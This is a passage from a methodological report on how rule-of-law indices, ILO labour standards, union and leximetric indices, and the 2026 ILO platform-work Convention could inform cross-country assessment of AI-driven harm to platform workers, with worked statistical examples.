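Business Ready relies on lawyers and employers, so the rider in country C has no say in C's labour score. The organisations that produce rule-of-law indices consult more people. The rule of law means, roughly, that published laws bind officials, companies and citizens alike and that courts apply them fairly. An assessor of AI harm could use such an index to judge how far C's statutes apply to the rider in practice, or could copy its methods. Among the best-known indices, the World Justice Project runs its own surveys, the Worldwide Governance Indicators pool other organisations' data, and V-Dem models how individual experts tend to give ratings.

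### Households and lawyers

The World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation, scores 143 countries and jurisdictions. Its 2026 edition came out in October, with Denmark first, followed by Norway, Finland and Sweden, as Säfvelin (2026) reports in *Auktoritarism är inte längre en trend*. The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025) describes two kinds of survey. Polling companies ask about 1,000 people per country 127 questions about their perceptions and 213 about their experiences, on subjects such as bribery, crime and dealing with officials. The Project also sends yearly questionnaires to practitioners and academics in civil, criminal and labour law and in public health. It received about 4,100 responses to these for the 2025 edition, an average of 29 per country. Some of the questions describe a hypothetical case in detail, much as Doing Business did with its imaginary store.

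Staff convert every answer to a number between 0 and 1 and average the answers to each question within a country. They rescale the results using 2015 as the base year, then average the question scores into 44 sub-factors, the sub-factors into eight factors, and the factors into one score. Household and expert answers usually have equal weight.

Averaging expert and household scores can hide the information most useful to an assessor. If experts in country C rate its courts at 0.70 and households rate them at 0.40, C gets 0.55, the same as a country where both groups answer 0.55. But the 0.30 gap is a good clue that C's courts work better for people who can afford a lawyer.

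Polls are expensive, so the Project repeats them only every few years. It polled two countries in 2025, so in most countries any change from the previous edition came from the experts alone. The Project also reminds returning experts of their previous year's answers. This reduces accidental changes, but it may discourage experts from changing their minds.

### Pooling 35 sources

The World Bank's revised Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 existing sources on over 200 economies (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). Fourteen of the sources are surveys of households or firms and 21 are expert assessments. The Bank scores six dimensions of governance, including the rule of law, and does not combine them into an overall index.

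The Bank first rescales each source to run from 0 to 1, so that an answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes 0.33. It then uses an unobserved components model, which treats each source as a noisy signal of something nobody can observe directly:

*y* = α + β(*g* + ε)

Here *y* is the figure from one source, *g* is the country's true level of governance, and α and β describe how that source uses its scale. The variance σ² of the error ε differs between sources. The model resembles the one for survey answers, with sources in place of questions. It assumes *g* has a standard deviation of 1 across countries.

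Each source gets a weight proportional to 1/σ², so noisier sources count less. The standard deviation of the estimate is

SD = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σ²)

and the Bank publishes a margin of 1.64 SD on either side, which should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that every source has σ = 1, that the world average is 0, and that every source puts both A and B at −1 after rescaling. The only difference is that A has more sources.

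| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sources | 15 | 3 |
| Level according to every source | −1 | −1 |
| Weight of each source | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Estimate | −0.94 | −0.75 |
| Margin | ±0.41 | ±0.82 |

B scores better than A although the sources rate the two countries the same. When evidence is thin, the model moves the estimate towards the world average, which is a reasonable guess if nothing else is known. In a ranking of AI harm, however, this would make badly governed countries that few people had studied look better than they are. Only the margin of error indicates the problem, and readers who look at the ranking alone won't see it.

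Scores can also change because sources are added or dropped. The World Bank gives this as a reason for not extending the series before 1996, when fewer sources existed.

### Modelling the coders

V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is based at the University of Gothenburg and draws on over 4,200 country experts. Around five of them independently rate each country in each year, usually by choosing a category on a short scale. Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, use item response theory, a family of models that psychologists developed for tests, to turn these ratings into scores. In its basic form,

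P(coder *r* chooses category *k* or lower) = Φ(γ*ᵣₖ* − β*ᵣz*)

where *z* is the true level in that country and year, and Φ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The threshold γ*ᵣₖ* marks where coder *r* switches from category *k* to the next one up. The reliability β*ᵣ* measures how closely the coder's ratings follow *z*. If it is near zero, the ratings are almost unrelated to the truth.

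Suppose that two coders with a reliability of 1 rate how fairly courts treat workers, on a scale from 0 to 4. The strict coder's threshold between a rating of 2 and a rating of 3 is a true level of 1, and the lenient coder's is 0. At a true level of 0.5, the strict coder has a 69 per cent chance of choosing 2 or lower, and the lenient coder has a 31 per cent chance. If the strict coder rates only country A and the lenient coder rates only country B, nobody can tell from their ratings whether country B has fairer courts or a more lenient coder.

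To compare countries, V-Dem needs coders whose work overlaps. Some "bridge" coders rate a second country over many years, and "lateral" coders rate several countries for a single year. Experts also rate anchoring vignettes, which link coders who have no real country in common. According to V-Dem's *Methodology*, the published data include a best estimate and a credible region, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval.

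The reliability estimates depend on agreement between coders, so the ratings may miss what informal workers experience. B's five coders might be four commercial lawyers and one organiser of street vendors. If the lawyers share a view of the courts and the organiser keeps disagreeing, the model will tend to treat the organiser as unreliable and give that person's ratings less weight, even if only the organiser knows what happens to vendors who complain.

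### A gap of six places

Australia is 12th in the World Justice Project's 2026 index with a score of 0.80, and the United Kingdom is 18th with 0.78, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026), which marks both positions as still to be confirmed. The United Kingdom was 14th the year before, but its four-place fall is easy to overstate because countries several places apart can have similar scores. The Project rounds scores to two decimal places, so the gap between Australia and the United Kingdom could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.03.

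LawFuel gives no margins of error. The Project refers readers to an audit by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre for confidence intervals. If each score had a hypothetical margin of ±0.02, Australia's true score could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.82 and the United Kingdom's from 0.76 to 0.80. Because these ranges overlap, the six-place gap in rank would not establish a real difference between the countries.

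Overlap is only a rough test, though. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between two scores is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028. That is larger than the gap of 0.02, so both tests give the same result here. With margins of ±0.012, the ranges would still overlap slightly, but the margin on the difference would be about 0.017, and Australia's lead would exceed it. Requiring ranges not to overlap is therefore too strict, though it makes false claims of a difference less likely.

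Margins of error rule out many comparisons between countries. Jiang and colleagues report that 69 per cent of country pairs differed significantly on the rule of law in 2024. For about 6,000 of the 19,900 possible pairs among 200 economies, then, the Bank's data does not show a significant difference. Changes over time are even harder to detect. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7 per cent of economies improved significantly on a typical dimension and 6 per cent declined, judged by whether the margins of error for the two years overlapped.

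The World Justice Project tests whether each country's factor scores changed from one year to the next. It estimates the error using 100 random samples drawn from the pooled respondents of both years, and marks changes that are significant at the 10 per cent level with an asterisk. With 143 countries and eight factors, this makes 1,144 tests a year, so about 114 asterisks would appear by chance even if nothing had changed in any country.

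### Agreement between indices

One way to check an index is to compare it with others. In *Measuring the Rule of Law*, Versteeg and Ginsburg (2017) compared four major indicators that defined and measured the rule of law differently. They expected weak correlations but found that all four were highly correlated, three of them at more than 0.95 with each other. The indicators also correlated with a widely used measure of corruption. Versteeg and Ginsburg suggest that the indicators might capture something broader, such as impartial administration.

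The agreement may mean that all the indices are accurate, or that lawyers, academics and managers share a general impression of each country and apply it to every question they get. The indices may also agree because they use the same data. The World Justice Project and V-Dem are both sources for the Worldwide Governance Indicators, and Transparency International uses both in its Corruption Perceptions Index for 2025.

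Shared impressions would also make the published margins too small, because the formula for SD treats the sources' errors as independent. If half of the error variance in A's 15 sources were common to all of them, perhaps because the experts read the same newspapers, the typical error in A's estimate would be about 0.69, not 0.25. Adding more sources of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Jiang and colleagues exclude expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing sources, but they accept that expert judgements may still overlap.

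A high correlation between two indices is mostly evidence that they agree on large differences between countries, such as that between Denmark and a country at war. Even at a correlation of 0.95, their scores for the same country typically differ by about a third of a standard deviation. Near the middle of a ranking of 143 countries with normally distributed scores, that is about 18 places.

The components of the rule of law may not vary together. *How to Measure the Rule of Law* divides it into eight dimensions and finds that the correlations between them are usually very low, so combining them loses much information. The two findings are compatible if experts answering broad questions fall back on a general impression, while narrower indicators pick up real differences. A general impression would obscure the gap between Country C's good statutes and its absent inspectors. An assessor who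 needs to know about labour inspection should therefore look for a measure of inspection, even if three well-known indices agree about C.

### Do experts follow the news?

Expert ratings might also drift over time. Many expert-coded indices show democracy declining around the world. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at indicators that need little judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They suggested that coders may have become more pessimistic as the news filled with warnings about democracy, or that leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss. They could not rule out a major decline that only human judgement can detect, but argued that the existing evidence did not justify claiming one.

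V-Dem scholars replied that the answer depends heavily on how researchers define and measure democracy. An election count can stay the same while a government takes over the courts. Little and Meng had also noted that many coders live in the United States, where alarm was loudest. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replied for the campaign group Freedom House that this is not true of most of its analysts. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* looked for the suggested bias in 19 waves of surveys about American democracy, including among people who had coded for V-Dem, and did not find it. But it could not test the hypothesis directly, and it covered only one country.

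Neither side has settled the matter, partly because coders do not explain their scores. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* notes that V-Dem's coders marked Ukraine down under a new government that held relatively free and fair elections and arrested no opposition leaders. They might have been reacting to breakaway regions under Russian control or the closure of Russian television channels, but the paper concludes that "we can only guess". The political scientist Seraphine Maerz proposes having language models draft background notes with references for each country and year, for V-Dem's coders to check.

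Raters of AI harm are at least as exposed to the influence of news coverage as rule-of-law raters are. If a platform closes the same number of accounts in 2025 and 2026, but newspapers run many more stories about algorithms firing people in 2026, a rater may score the second year more harshly. Repeating the same vignettes each year would reveal a change in the rater's standards, but not in the rater's beliefs about the country. To detect a change in beliefs, an assessor could mix old case files, with the dates removed, into each year's batch.

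Objective counts have the opposite weakness. A platform that stops closing accounts and starts sending unwanted riders fewer orders would appear to have improved.

### Choices that disappear into a number

The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry made a more general criticism in *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), which Versteeg and Ginsburg cite in their follow-up to *Measuring the Rule of Law*. To produce a number about violence or human rights, somebody has to decide which events count, how to categorize them and whose records to accept. Experts far from the events usually make these decisions, and readers see only the number.

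For the 2025 revision of the Worldwide Governance Indicators, World Bank staff reviewed every political indicator and kept only those that research had linked to economic outcomes. They dropped the right to associate and assemble peacefully, among other concepts, because the evidence linking it to the economy was modest and depended on context. Whether a worker can safely join a union depends on that right. Scores with and without the 27 removed indicators correlated at 0.99, so someone comparing countries would be unlikely to notice the change.

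The World Bank explained its decision to remove indicators, listed the ones it removed and promised to publish its data and code with each release. It also encourages users to consult the individual indicators behind a score. Merry's complaint about hidden choices therefore has less force here than against an index that gives no reasons. But documentation doesn't settle who should make the choices. Economists judged freedom of association by its effect on growth, and a panel of workers might have used a different criterion.

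### Workers outside formal institutions

Informal workers are most likely to be represented in the World Justice Project's polls, which cover ordinary households. The Project used to poll only three large cities in each country and is replacing those polls with national ones. It reports national polls in 115 countries, but its own list shows about 45 countries whose latest poll covered only named cities, including Bangladesh in 2016, Ethiopia in 2017 and Uganda in 2018. In Rwanda it interviewed 316 people, all in Kigali. City polls can reach delivery riders but miss farm labourers and most rural home workers.

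Even in a city, few adults ride for a platform. If 1 per cent do, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten riders. If three of the ten had lost an account, the estimated rate would be 30 per cent, with a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. A general household poll can measure how people in B see the police, but it includes too few couriers to measure how software treats them.

Survey questions about courts are also hard to answer for people who have never dealt with one. A street vendor can say from experience whether an official demanded a bribe, but can only guess whether judges handle contract disputes quickly, or repeat what others say. The World Justice Project warns that the concepts it measures may mean different things in different countries. It also discards statistical outliers and partially completed surveys, so if the vendor skips questions that don't apply, it may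 throw out the whole interview, including the answers about bribes.

In B, a community elder or the head of a riders' association may settle a rider's dispute. The Project collects data on such informal justice but leaves these data out of its scores and rankings to keep countries comparable. That is defensible, since a village council and a labour tribunal are hard to put on one scale, but it means the index covers the system A's riders use and omits the one B's riders use.

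The Worldwide Governance Indicators define the rule of law in terms of contracts, property rights, police, courts and crime. Household and firm surveys supply slightly under a quarter of the observations. Four of these surveys question businesses, and some of those question only executives. V-Dem relies on experts instead of household or firm surveys, so the treatment of informal workers affects its ratings only if the experts know about it. The same was true of Doing Business, which relied on panels of lawyers. Such experts may be adequate for C, whose riders have rights they can't enforce, but they are a weaker guide to B, where most workers never deal with the institutions the experts know.

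### What an AI-harm monitor could borrow

Having several people rate each case is the easiest of the indices' techniques to copy. If raters' errors are independent, using five raters instead of one cuts random error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. But if each rating takes half an hour, 1,000 cases would need 2,500 hours of work instead of 500. Language models would be much cheaper, but five runs of one model share its errors, so they can't replace five raters.

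Comparing countries also requires links between their raters. V-Dem's bridge coders have to know two countries well, and few people know how platforms treat riders in both Lyon and Lagos. Those who do may be lawyers or academics whose view of Lagos differs from a rider's. Vignettes don't require raters who know two countries and cost little to add, so a small monitor should start with them and recruit bridge raters where it can. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of V-Dem's experts about pessimism and their ratings of democracy. Monitors of AI harm could similarly ask their raters how worried they are about AI and check whether the answers predict harsher scores.

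Margins of error are easy to calculate, but a monitor that publishes them gives up a good deal of publicity. A minister who asks whether a country improved this year will usually hear that nobody can tell. The monitor may also lose readers to a rival that prints a clean ranking, as the World Bank's managers feared when reviewers told them to drop theirs. Judging by the Worldwide Governance Indicators, though, a monitor that leaves the margins out would present perhaps a third of its comparisons as findings when they are not.

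Combining polls, experts and administrative records helps catch what any one of them misses, but only if they fail for different reasons. A survey of 400 riders in B would narrow the margin of error on a rate of 30 per cent to about 4.5 percentage points. A general poll would need about 40,000 interviews to reach 400 riders, so researchers would have to recruit them at restaurants or through their associations. Riders who had already lost their accounts would be the hardest to find.

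A monitor would also have to decide whether to revise past scores when better information arrives. V-Dem allows its coders to revise past ratings, and coders leave and join with every release. V-Dem warns on its download page that comparing absolute values between versions can be misleading. Revisions make the latest series more accurate, but they require the monitor to recalculate every earlier year and keep the old releases available. A government that disputes its score can then check whether its riders' treatment changed or only the raters' opinion of it.

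## Can international labour standards serve as the common yardstick?

A government that disputes its score can also dispute the standard behind it. The World Bank's "Employing Workers" indicator was easy to dispute because the Bank's own staff had decided that fewer rules were better. The ILO's standards are harder to dismiss because governments, employers' organisations and unions negotiate and vote on them. Assessors of AI harm who used these standards would not have to decide for themselves how employers should treat workers.

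### A floor under every country

The ILO's main standards are conventions, which are treaties that bind a country only if it ratifies them. In 1998 the ILO's members adopted a declaration that named a few rights as fundamental. Every member must respect and promote these because it belongs to the ILO, whether or not it has ratified the conventions that spell them out. Since 2022 there have been five:

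- freedom of association, which includes joining a union, and the right to bargain collectively
- freedom from forced labour
- an end to child labour
- protection against discrimination at work
- workplaces that are safe and healthy.

International labour standards form a floor, a minimum that applies everywhere whatever the local norm. De Stefano (2026) points out in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that, under the ILO's constitution, no convention can weaken better protection that a country already gives.

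A floor of fundamental rights suits a comparison between very different countries because it is low enough for poor countries to meet. But a rubric built only on that floor gives every country above it the same score. If the rider in country A has unemployment insurance and access to a tribunal, and a rider elsewhere has neither but suffers no breach of a fundamental right, the two countries score equally.

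The floor applies to every member, but supervision depends on ratification. A country that has ratified a convention must report regularly on how it applies the convention, and a committee of independent experts examines the reports. A country that has not ratified it faces much lighter checks. China, India and the United States, which have the world's three largest workforces, have ratified neither of the two main conventions on organising and bargaining, No. 87 and No. 98.

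### Do common standards help poor countries or shut out their exports?

In the 1990s several rich countries wanted the World Trade Organization to let members restrict imports from countries that violated basic labour rights. Many developing countries objected that low wages were their main advantage in trade and that the rule would become an excuse for tariffs. Trade ministers rejected the idea in Singapore in 1996 and left labour standards to the ILO. The ILO's 1998 declaration reflects this dispute by stating that nobody should use labour standards for protectionist purposes and that the declaration should not call any country's comparative advantage into question.

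Supporters of common standards reply that the fundamental rights do not set wages, so a country can ban forced labour and still have low labour costs. The OECD's *Trade, Employment and Labour Standards* (1996) found no evidence that countries with weak basic rights exported more successfully than others. Poor countries also compete mostly with one another. If Bangladesh lets its garment workers organise and a rival does not, Bangladesh may lose orders to the rival. A standard that binds both countries removes that disadvantage.

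The reply is strongest for forced labour and weaker for the right to organise, since unions exist partly to raise wages. Opponents can also point to cases where outside pressure hurt the people it was meant to help. In the early 1990s, after a bill in the US Congress proposed banning imports made with child labour, Bangladeshi garment factories dismissed an estimated 50,000 children. UNICEF's *The State of the World's Children 1997* reports that follow-up visits found children in more dangerous work, including stone-crushing and prostitution.

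Other cases went better. Under a 1999 agreement, the United States let Cambodia export more clothing if conditions in its factories improved, and ILO inspectors checked the factories. Garment exports kept growing. *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (Harrison and Scorse, 2010) found sharp wage increases and no significant job losses at Indonesian factories that campaigners had targeted, although profits fell and small plants became more likely to close.

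The difference between Bangladesh and Cambodia seems to lie in what happened to workers after a breach was found. Under the American bill, buyers and factory owners could solve the problem by getting rid of the child workers. The Cambodian agreement rewarded improvements in the same factories. Neither case settles whether standards in general help or harm workers, and both concern export industries, which employ only a small share of workers in most poor countries.

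An AI rubric would reopen the argument over protectionism, because data labelling is an export. If a monitor marked Kenya down because its labellers earn less per hour than French ones, clients might move their contracts to a country the monitor did not cover. If it marked Kenya down only where a contractor dismissed labellers for organising, the easiest way to improve the score would be to stop dismissing them. A rubric based on the fundamental rights is therefore easier to defend against a charge of protectionism than one that scores pay. However, it would miss low pay, which labellers might consider their biggest problem.

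### Turning rights into a score

The UN already scores every ILO member state's compliance with one of the five fundamental rights, freedom of association and collective bargaining. The score is indicator 8.8.2 of the Sustainable Development Goals, and the world average of 4.83 quoted earlier comes from it. The ILO's *Indicator 8.8.2* (2023) describes the scoring method.

Coders read six kinds of ILO document, such as the reports of the expert committee and the decisions of a committee that hears complaints about union rights. If a country has not ratified either or both of Conventions No. 87 and No. 98, they also read its national law on the subjects of the unratified conventions. They check these sources against a list of possible violations and fill in a column of 180 cells for each country and year. A cell is 1 if any source reports that violation and 0 if none does.

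Each cell has a weight. To set the weights, the ILO surveyed labour law specialists twice by email, using the Delphi method, in which experts who don't know each other's identities answer the same questions in successive rounds. The coders multiply each cell by its weight and add up the results. If *x* is the sum,

score = *x* × 10 / 95,

with *x* capped at 95. A score of 0 is the best and 10 is the worst. In the ILO's worked example, an imaginary country has 15 violations, including the killing of trade unionists (weight 2.00), the exclusion of some workers from the right to join unions (1.86) and limits on unions' control of their own finances (1.59). The 15 weights add up to 27.05, so the score is 27.05 × 10 / 95 = 2.85.

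The weights are close together. A killing adds 0.21 to the score and interference with a union's finances adds 0.17. Because each cell records only whether a violation occurred, fifty murdered organisers add the same amount as one. The ILO treats the worst systems separately, adding 3.5 points for general bans on independent organisations or collective bargaining, which is as much as about 18 ordinary violations.

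Binary coding also hides informality. A law that denies domestic workers the right to join a union is coded the same way as one that denies it to all self-employed workers. Either exclusion adds about 0.2 to the score, though the first might affect 2 per cent of workers and the second 60 per cent.

The ILO states that the indicator is "not intended as a tool to compare compliance among ILO member States" because countries have unequal reporting duties. Here again, the problem is that detection rates differ. Suppose two countries each commit 20 violations in law and 20 in practice, all with a weight of 1.8. The first has ratified both conventions, and the ILO's documents mention 80 per cent of its violations, or 32. The second has ratified neither. Coders find 16 of its legal violations by reading its laws, but only 5 of its violations in practice, which come to light mainly through complaints.

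| | Ratified both | Ratified neither |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 40 | 40 |
| Violations coded | 32 | 21 |
| Weighted sum | 57.6 | 37.8 |
| Score (0 best, 10 worst) | 6.1 | 4.0 |

A country that accepts scrutiny can look much worse than one that doesn't. Coding national laws corrects part of this gap, but it can't show what employers do. A country's score could even worsen when it ratifies a convention, because more people then examine the country.

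The ILO also attaches a warning to a country's score if comparison with an outside index suggests that the documents contain too little information about that country. Governments, employers and unions had another reason to be careful, because they do not all accept the conclusions of the documents that the coders read. Employers have long disputed whether Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike, which the indicator covers. The ILO trained teams of lawyers independently to check whether the coding was reproducible, but its description gives no figure for how often they agreed.

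The scores are sometimes published without these warnings. The UN publishes regional and world averages, which combine scores from countries with different reporting duties. Our World in Data's *Level of national compliance with labor rights* (2026) describes higher scores as better compliance, but on the ILO's scale they mean worse compliance.

### Union reports

The ITUC, the union confederation that criticised the World Bank's rankings, openly compares countries in its Global Rights Index. The index rates them from 1 to 5+, the worst rating, which means that the rule of law has broken down. The index's standards come from ILO conventions, according to Education International's *Global rights index stresses the critical connection between workers rights and democracy*. Its evidence comes from the ITUC's member unions. The 2025 edition had 97 indicators, according to DevelopmentAid's *ITUC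 Global Rights Index 2025 reveals sharp decline in workers rights* (2025).

The latest edition, ITUC (2026), covers 151 countries and names the ten worst, including Belarus, Myanmar, Argentina and Panama. It leaves out countries where information is scarce or impossible to verify. Leaving them out is more honest than giving them a good score, but they may include some of the most dangerous places to organise a union.

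Unions know about dismissals and threats that never reach an ILO committee, so their reports add cases that the ILO's records miss. But unions also campaign, and this can affect what they report. The ITUC's foreword describes the year's results as evidence of a "billionaire coup against democracy", and a national federation in dispute with its government has an incentive to report the worst. Unions could also report more each year because they have become better at collecting cases. The ITUC says that authorities arrested or detained workers in 75 countries, up from 71 the year before, but the figures alone don't show whether arrests increased or reporting improved.

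The ITUC's presentation makes small changes look large. Europe's average rating worsened from 2.78 to 2.80, its worst level since the index began. Albania and France got worse ratings and the United Kingdom got a better one. If each moved by one category, the net change is one step spread over 41 countries, or about 0.02, which is the whole decline. Some violations are also nearly universal, so recording whether they occur does little to distinguish between countries. The ITUC found violations of the right to strike in 87 per cent of countries, so a yes/no question about strikes separates only the remaining 20 from the rest.

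### What the law grants

A third method is to code the laws themselves, which researchers call leximetrics. The best-known dataset, from the University of Cambridge's Centre for Business Research, covers 117 countries from 1970 to 2022. It scores 40 features of labour law from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more protection. The features cover forms of employment, working time, dismissal, employee representation and industrial action. Coders look at statutes, court decisions and those collective agreements that have much the same effect as a statute.

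Many of the scores are graded. For redundancy pay, a country scores 0 if the law requires none for a worker with three years' service, 0.5 if it requires six weeks' pay, and 1 if it requires 12 weeks' pay or more. More protection means a higher score, whereas the World Bank used to favour less protection, but the Cambridge researchers present the scores as a measure of law, not a verdict on which country is best. In 2019, Adams, Bishop and colleagues used the data to study employment and found that stronger protection was associated with slightly higher employment and a larger share of national income for workers, contrary to Botero and colleagues' findings.

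### Three pictures of India

The three methods give quite different results for India, where nearly 90 per cent of employment is informal, according to the *India Employment Report 2024* by the ILO and the Institute for Human Development.

| | Indicator 8.8.2 | ITUC index | Cambridge dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | ILO documents, plus national law where a country has not ratified | Reports from unions | Statutes, court decisions, some collective agreements |
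| Subject | Organising and bargaining | Mainly union rights and civil liberties | Labour law, including dismissal and hours |
| Scale | 0 (best) to 10 (worst) | 1 (best) to 5+ (worst) | 0 to 1, higher for more protection |
| What counts for India | Mostly the text of federal law | Arrests, surveillance and threats that unions report | Strict rules on dismissal in larger workplaces |

The Cambridge method gives India a generous score. For decades the Industrial Disputes Act required factories with 100 or more workers to get the government's permission before making anyone redundant. It also required 15 days' pay for each year of service, so a worker with three years' service would get a little over six weeks' pay, which would score about 0.5 under the rule above. These rights are substantial by international standards, but the great majority of Indian workers are outside formal jobs, and redundancy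 law does little for somebody who sells vegetables or rides for an app.

The ITUC's index puts India in category 5, "no guarantee of rights", along with China (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). Indian unions told the ITUC that platforms had blocked or permanently closed the accounts of workers they suspected of union activity. In September 2025 one worker lost access to her account after saying that a customer had harassed her. She got it back only after agreeing to keep quiet about the harassment and to name the colleagues she had told. These practices would not show up in the text of the Industrial Disputes Act or in a count of its sections.

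Indicator 8.8.2 falls in between. Since India has ratified neither ILO Convention No. 87 nor No. 98, coders read its federal legislation. They leave out state laws, although Indian states make a good deal of labour law. Actual practice can affect the score through a complaint to the ILO, but a rider whose account has been blocked is unlikely to start one.

The methods disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because each relies on a different group of people to notice violations. All three cover informal workers poorly. The ITUC's index covers them best where somebody has organised them, as the Self Employed Women's Association has organised home-based workers and street vendors in India. In a country without such an organisation, the ITUC's member unions may know as little about informal workers as the World Bank's lawyers did.

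If country C scores well on the Cambridge dataset but badly on the ITUC's, employers there probably do not follow its labour laws, so an assessor has little reason to trust the country's AI rules until riders confirm that platforms follow them. A good ITUC rating does not reliably show that employers follow the law, because violations may have gone unreported.

### A convention about software

Until 2026 none of the ILO's conventions dealt directly with software that manages people. On 12 June that year the International Labour Conference adopted Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. These figures count delegates rather than countries, because each country's government, employer and worker representatives vote separately.

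The Convention covers platforms that use automated decision-making systems to organise or facilitate paid work, and everyone who works through them, whether employed or self-employed. According to the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, it applies to the formal and informal economy, and to work done online or in person. Governments must help to formalise platform work, for example by registering self-employed workers. The text does not mention AI, but its rules on automated systems cover systems that use AI. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the jobs covered, so a person who labels images through an app has the same protection as a delivery rider. A simple job board is not covered, because it does not match people, set prices or rate anyone.

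De Stefano's analysis is the most detailed so far. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations at the ITUC's request and tends to read vague phrases in workers' favour, but quotes the main articles in full, so readers can check the interpretation against the text. The table restates the duties that matter most for AI harm as yes-or-no questions for an assessor.

| Subject | What governments must secure | Possible yes/no question |
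|---|---|---|
| Automated systems (Article 13) | Platforms tell workers, before they start, that software monitors or evaluates them or makes decisions about their work, and how far it affects them | Did the worker get this information before the first job? |
| Explanation (Article 15) | On request, a written explanation of significant decisions that harm a worker's access to work or working arrangements | Did the worker receive a written explanation within 14 days of asking? |
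| Review (Article 15) | A review, "as appropriate", of decisions to withhold pay or close an account, with appropriate human involvement | Did a person who could reverse the decision look at it? |
| Pay (Articles 10 and 11) | Platforms pay what they owe in full and on time, and explain pay and deductions clearly | Did the worker receive everything owed, on time? |
| Safety (Articles 4 and 5) | Measures to prevent injury, and the right to leave work that seems seriously and imminently dangerous | Did the platform avoid penalising a worker who stopped because of danger? |
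| Account closure (Article 17) | A ban on closing or suspending accounts on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds | Was the ground for closing the account lawful? |

The first two questions are the easiest because an assessor only has to check whether the worker has a document. The 14-day limit is invented. The Convention only requires platforms to answer "without unreasonable delay", so an assessor would have to choose a number and use it everywhere. The question on review is harder. De Stefano argues that a program which reconsiders the case with the same data does not count as a review. A platform could still employ one person to click "confirm" on a thousand decisions a day, so the assessor also has to ask whether that person could reverse decisions and how often they did.

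Other duties are hard to treat this way. Article 14 requires "responsible use" of automated systems, in line with the five fundamental rights. De Stefano calls this "decent work by design" and compares it to the way data protection law expects engineers to build in privacy. Two assessors could easily disagree about whether a system is responsible, so they would do better to ask separately about discrimination, injury and retaliation against union members.

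### Where the national law comes back in

The answer to the question about account closure depends on the country. Article 17 bans closing an account on discriminatory or unlawful grounds, but it does not require a good reason for closure. What is unlawful depends mostly on national law. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" includes arbitrary closures that violate legal principles such as good faith. French contract law has a general duty of good faith, while English law traditionally has none. The same closure could therefore breach the article in France but not in England.

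Several other articles set standards relative to a country's own rules. Article 12 requires that platform workers get social security on terms no worse than those of other workers with the same employment status. In country B, where the self-employed have no unemployment insurance, the government complies even if a self-employed rider has none. Country A has to provide more to comply with the same article. Similarly, the minimum wage in Article 10 is the applicable one, "if any".

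Pay protection depends heavily on employment status. *Historic victory for platform workers*, from the transport unions' federation ITF, lists fair pay and cost recovery among the core protections. But Article 10, on pay, guarantees the minimum wage and compensation for costs only to workers in an employment relationship. For other workers, governments need only consider similar measures. Suppose the minimum wage is 4 an hour, and a self-employed rider works 40 hours, earns 200 and spends 60 on petrol. The rider is left with 3.50 an hour, which does not breach Article 10. The only protection is Article 9, which requires governments to make sure that workers are classified by the facts of their work. If those facts show that the rider is really an employee, the guarantee applies.

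An assessor can put the questions about information, explanation and review into a shared score, because they mean roughly the same thing in every country. The questions about pay, social security and unlawful grounds need a fixed reference that the Convention does not supply. Without one, they should be left out of comparisons between countries.

The duties also fall on governments, which then have to make platforms act. Each question therefore needs two answers, one about the law and one about what happened. Country C might require written explanations, yet only 8 of the 100 riders who ask for one might receive it. The answers would be "yes" for the law and 8 per cent for practice. Asking about each case, instead of once per country as indicator 8.8.2 does, also shows how many people a violation affects. Fairwork, a research project that rates individual platforms, asks companies comparable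 questions.

### Reservations and ratification

According to Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers*, the governments of China, Japan, Germany, France and South Africa voted for the Convention, the United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain and India abstained. The US representative, Lorenzo Riboni, objected to prescriptive binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy. His objection has some force for software, because a rule that named a particular kind of rating system could be out of date within a year or two. But the duty to give a reason for closing an account would probably still apply however the technology changed.

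In 2025, employers argued for a recommendation, which is non-binding guidance. After the conference chose a binding convention instead, they influenced its wording. According to De Stefano, employer and worker spokespersons negotiated the articles on responsible use, review and account closure in private. The phrases "as appropriate" and "appropriate measures" are probably among the concessions to employers. Article 24 also requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information. A platform could cite it to refuse to explain why its fraud filter closed an account, though De Stefano argues that the article cannot serve as a blanket excuse and that the negotiators made this clear. Labour Review's *The ILO Convention on Platform Labour*, a more critical account, also describes the text as a compromise between governments, employers and workers.

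ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so No. 193 can't bind anyone before June 2027. Littler, a law firm that advises employers, expects many European countries, but not the United States, to ratify it (*ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*). In Mauritius, union leaders met the Minister of Labour on 7 September 2026 to press for ratification (BWI, *Mauritius*).

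An assessor should use the Convention's text as a list of questions and ask them in every country, without waiting for ratifications or awarding points for them. Scoring only the countries that ratify would repeat the problem with indicator 8.8.2, because willing countries would be examined and the others would not. A government that abstained could fairly complain of being judged by a treaty it never accepted. That complaint is weaker where a question only applies one of the five fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination, because every ILO member has already accepted those.

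### Harm that breaks no rule

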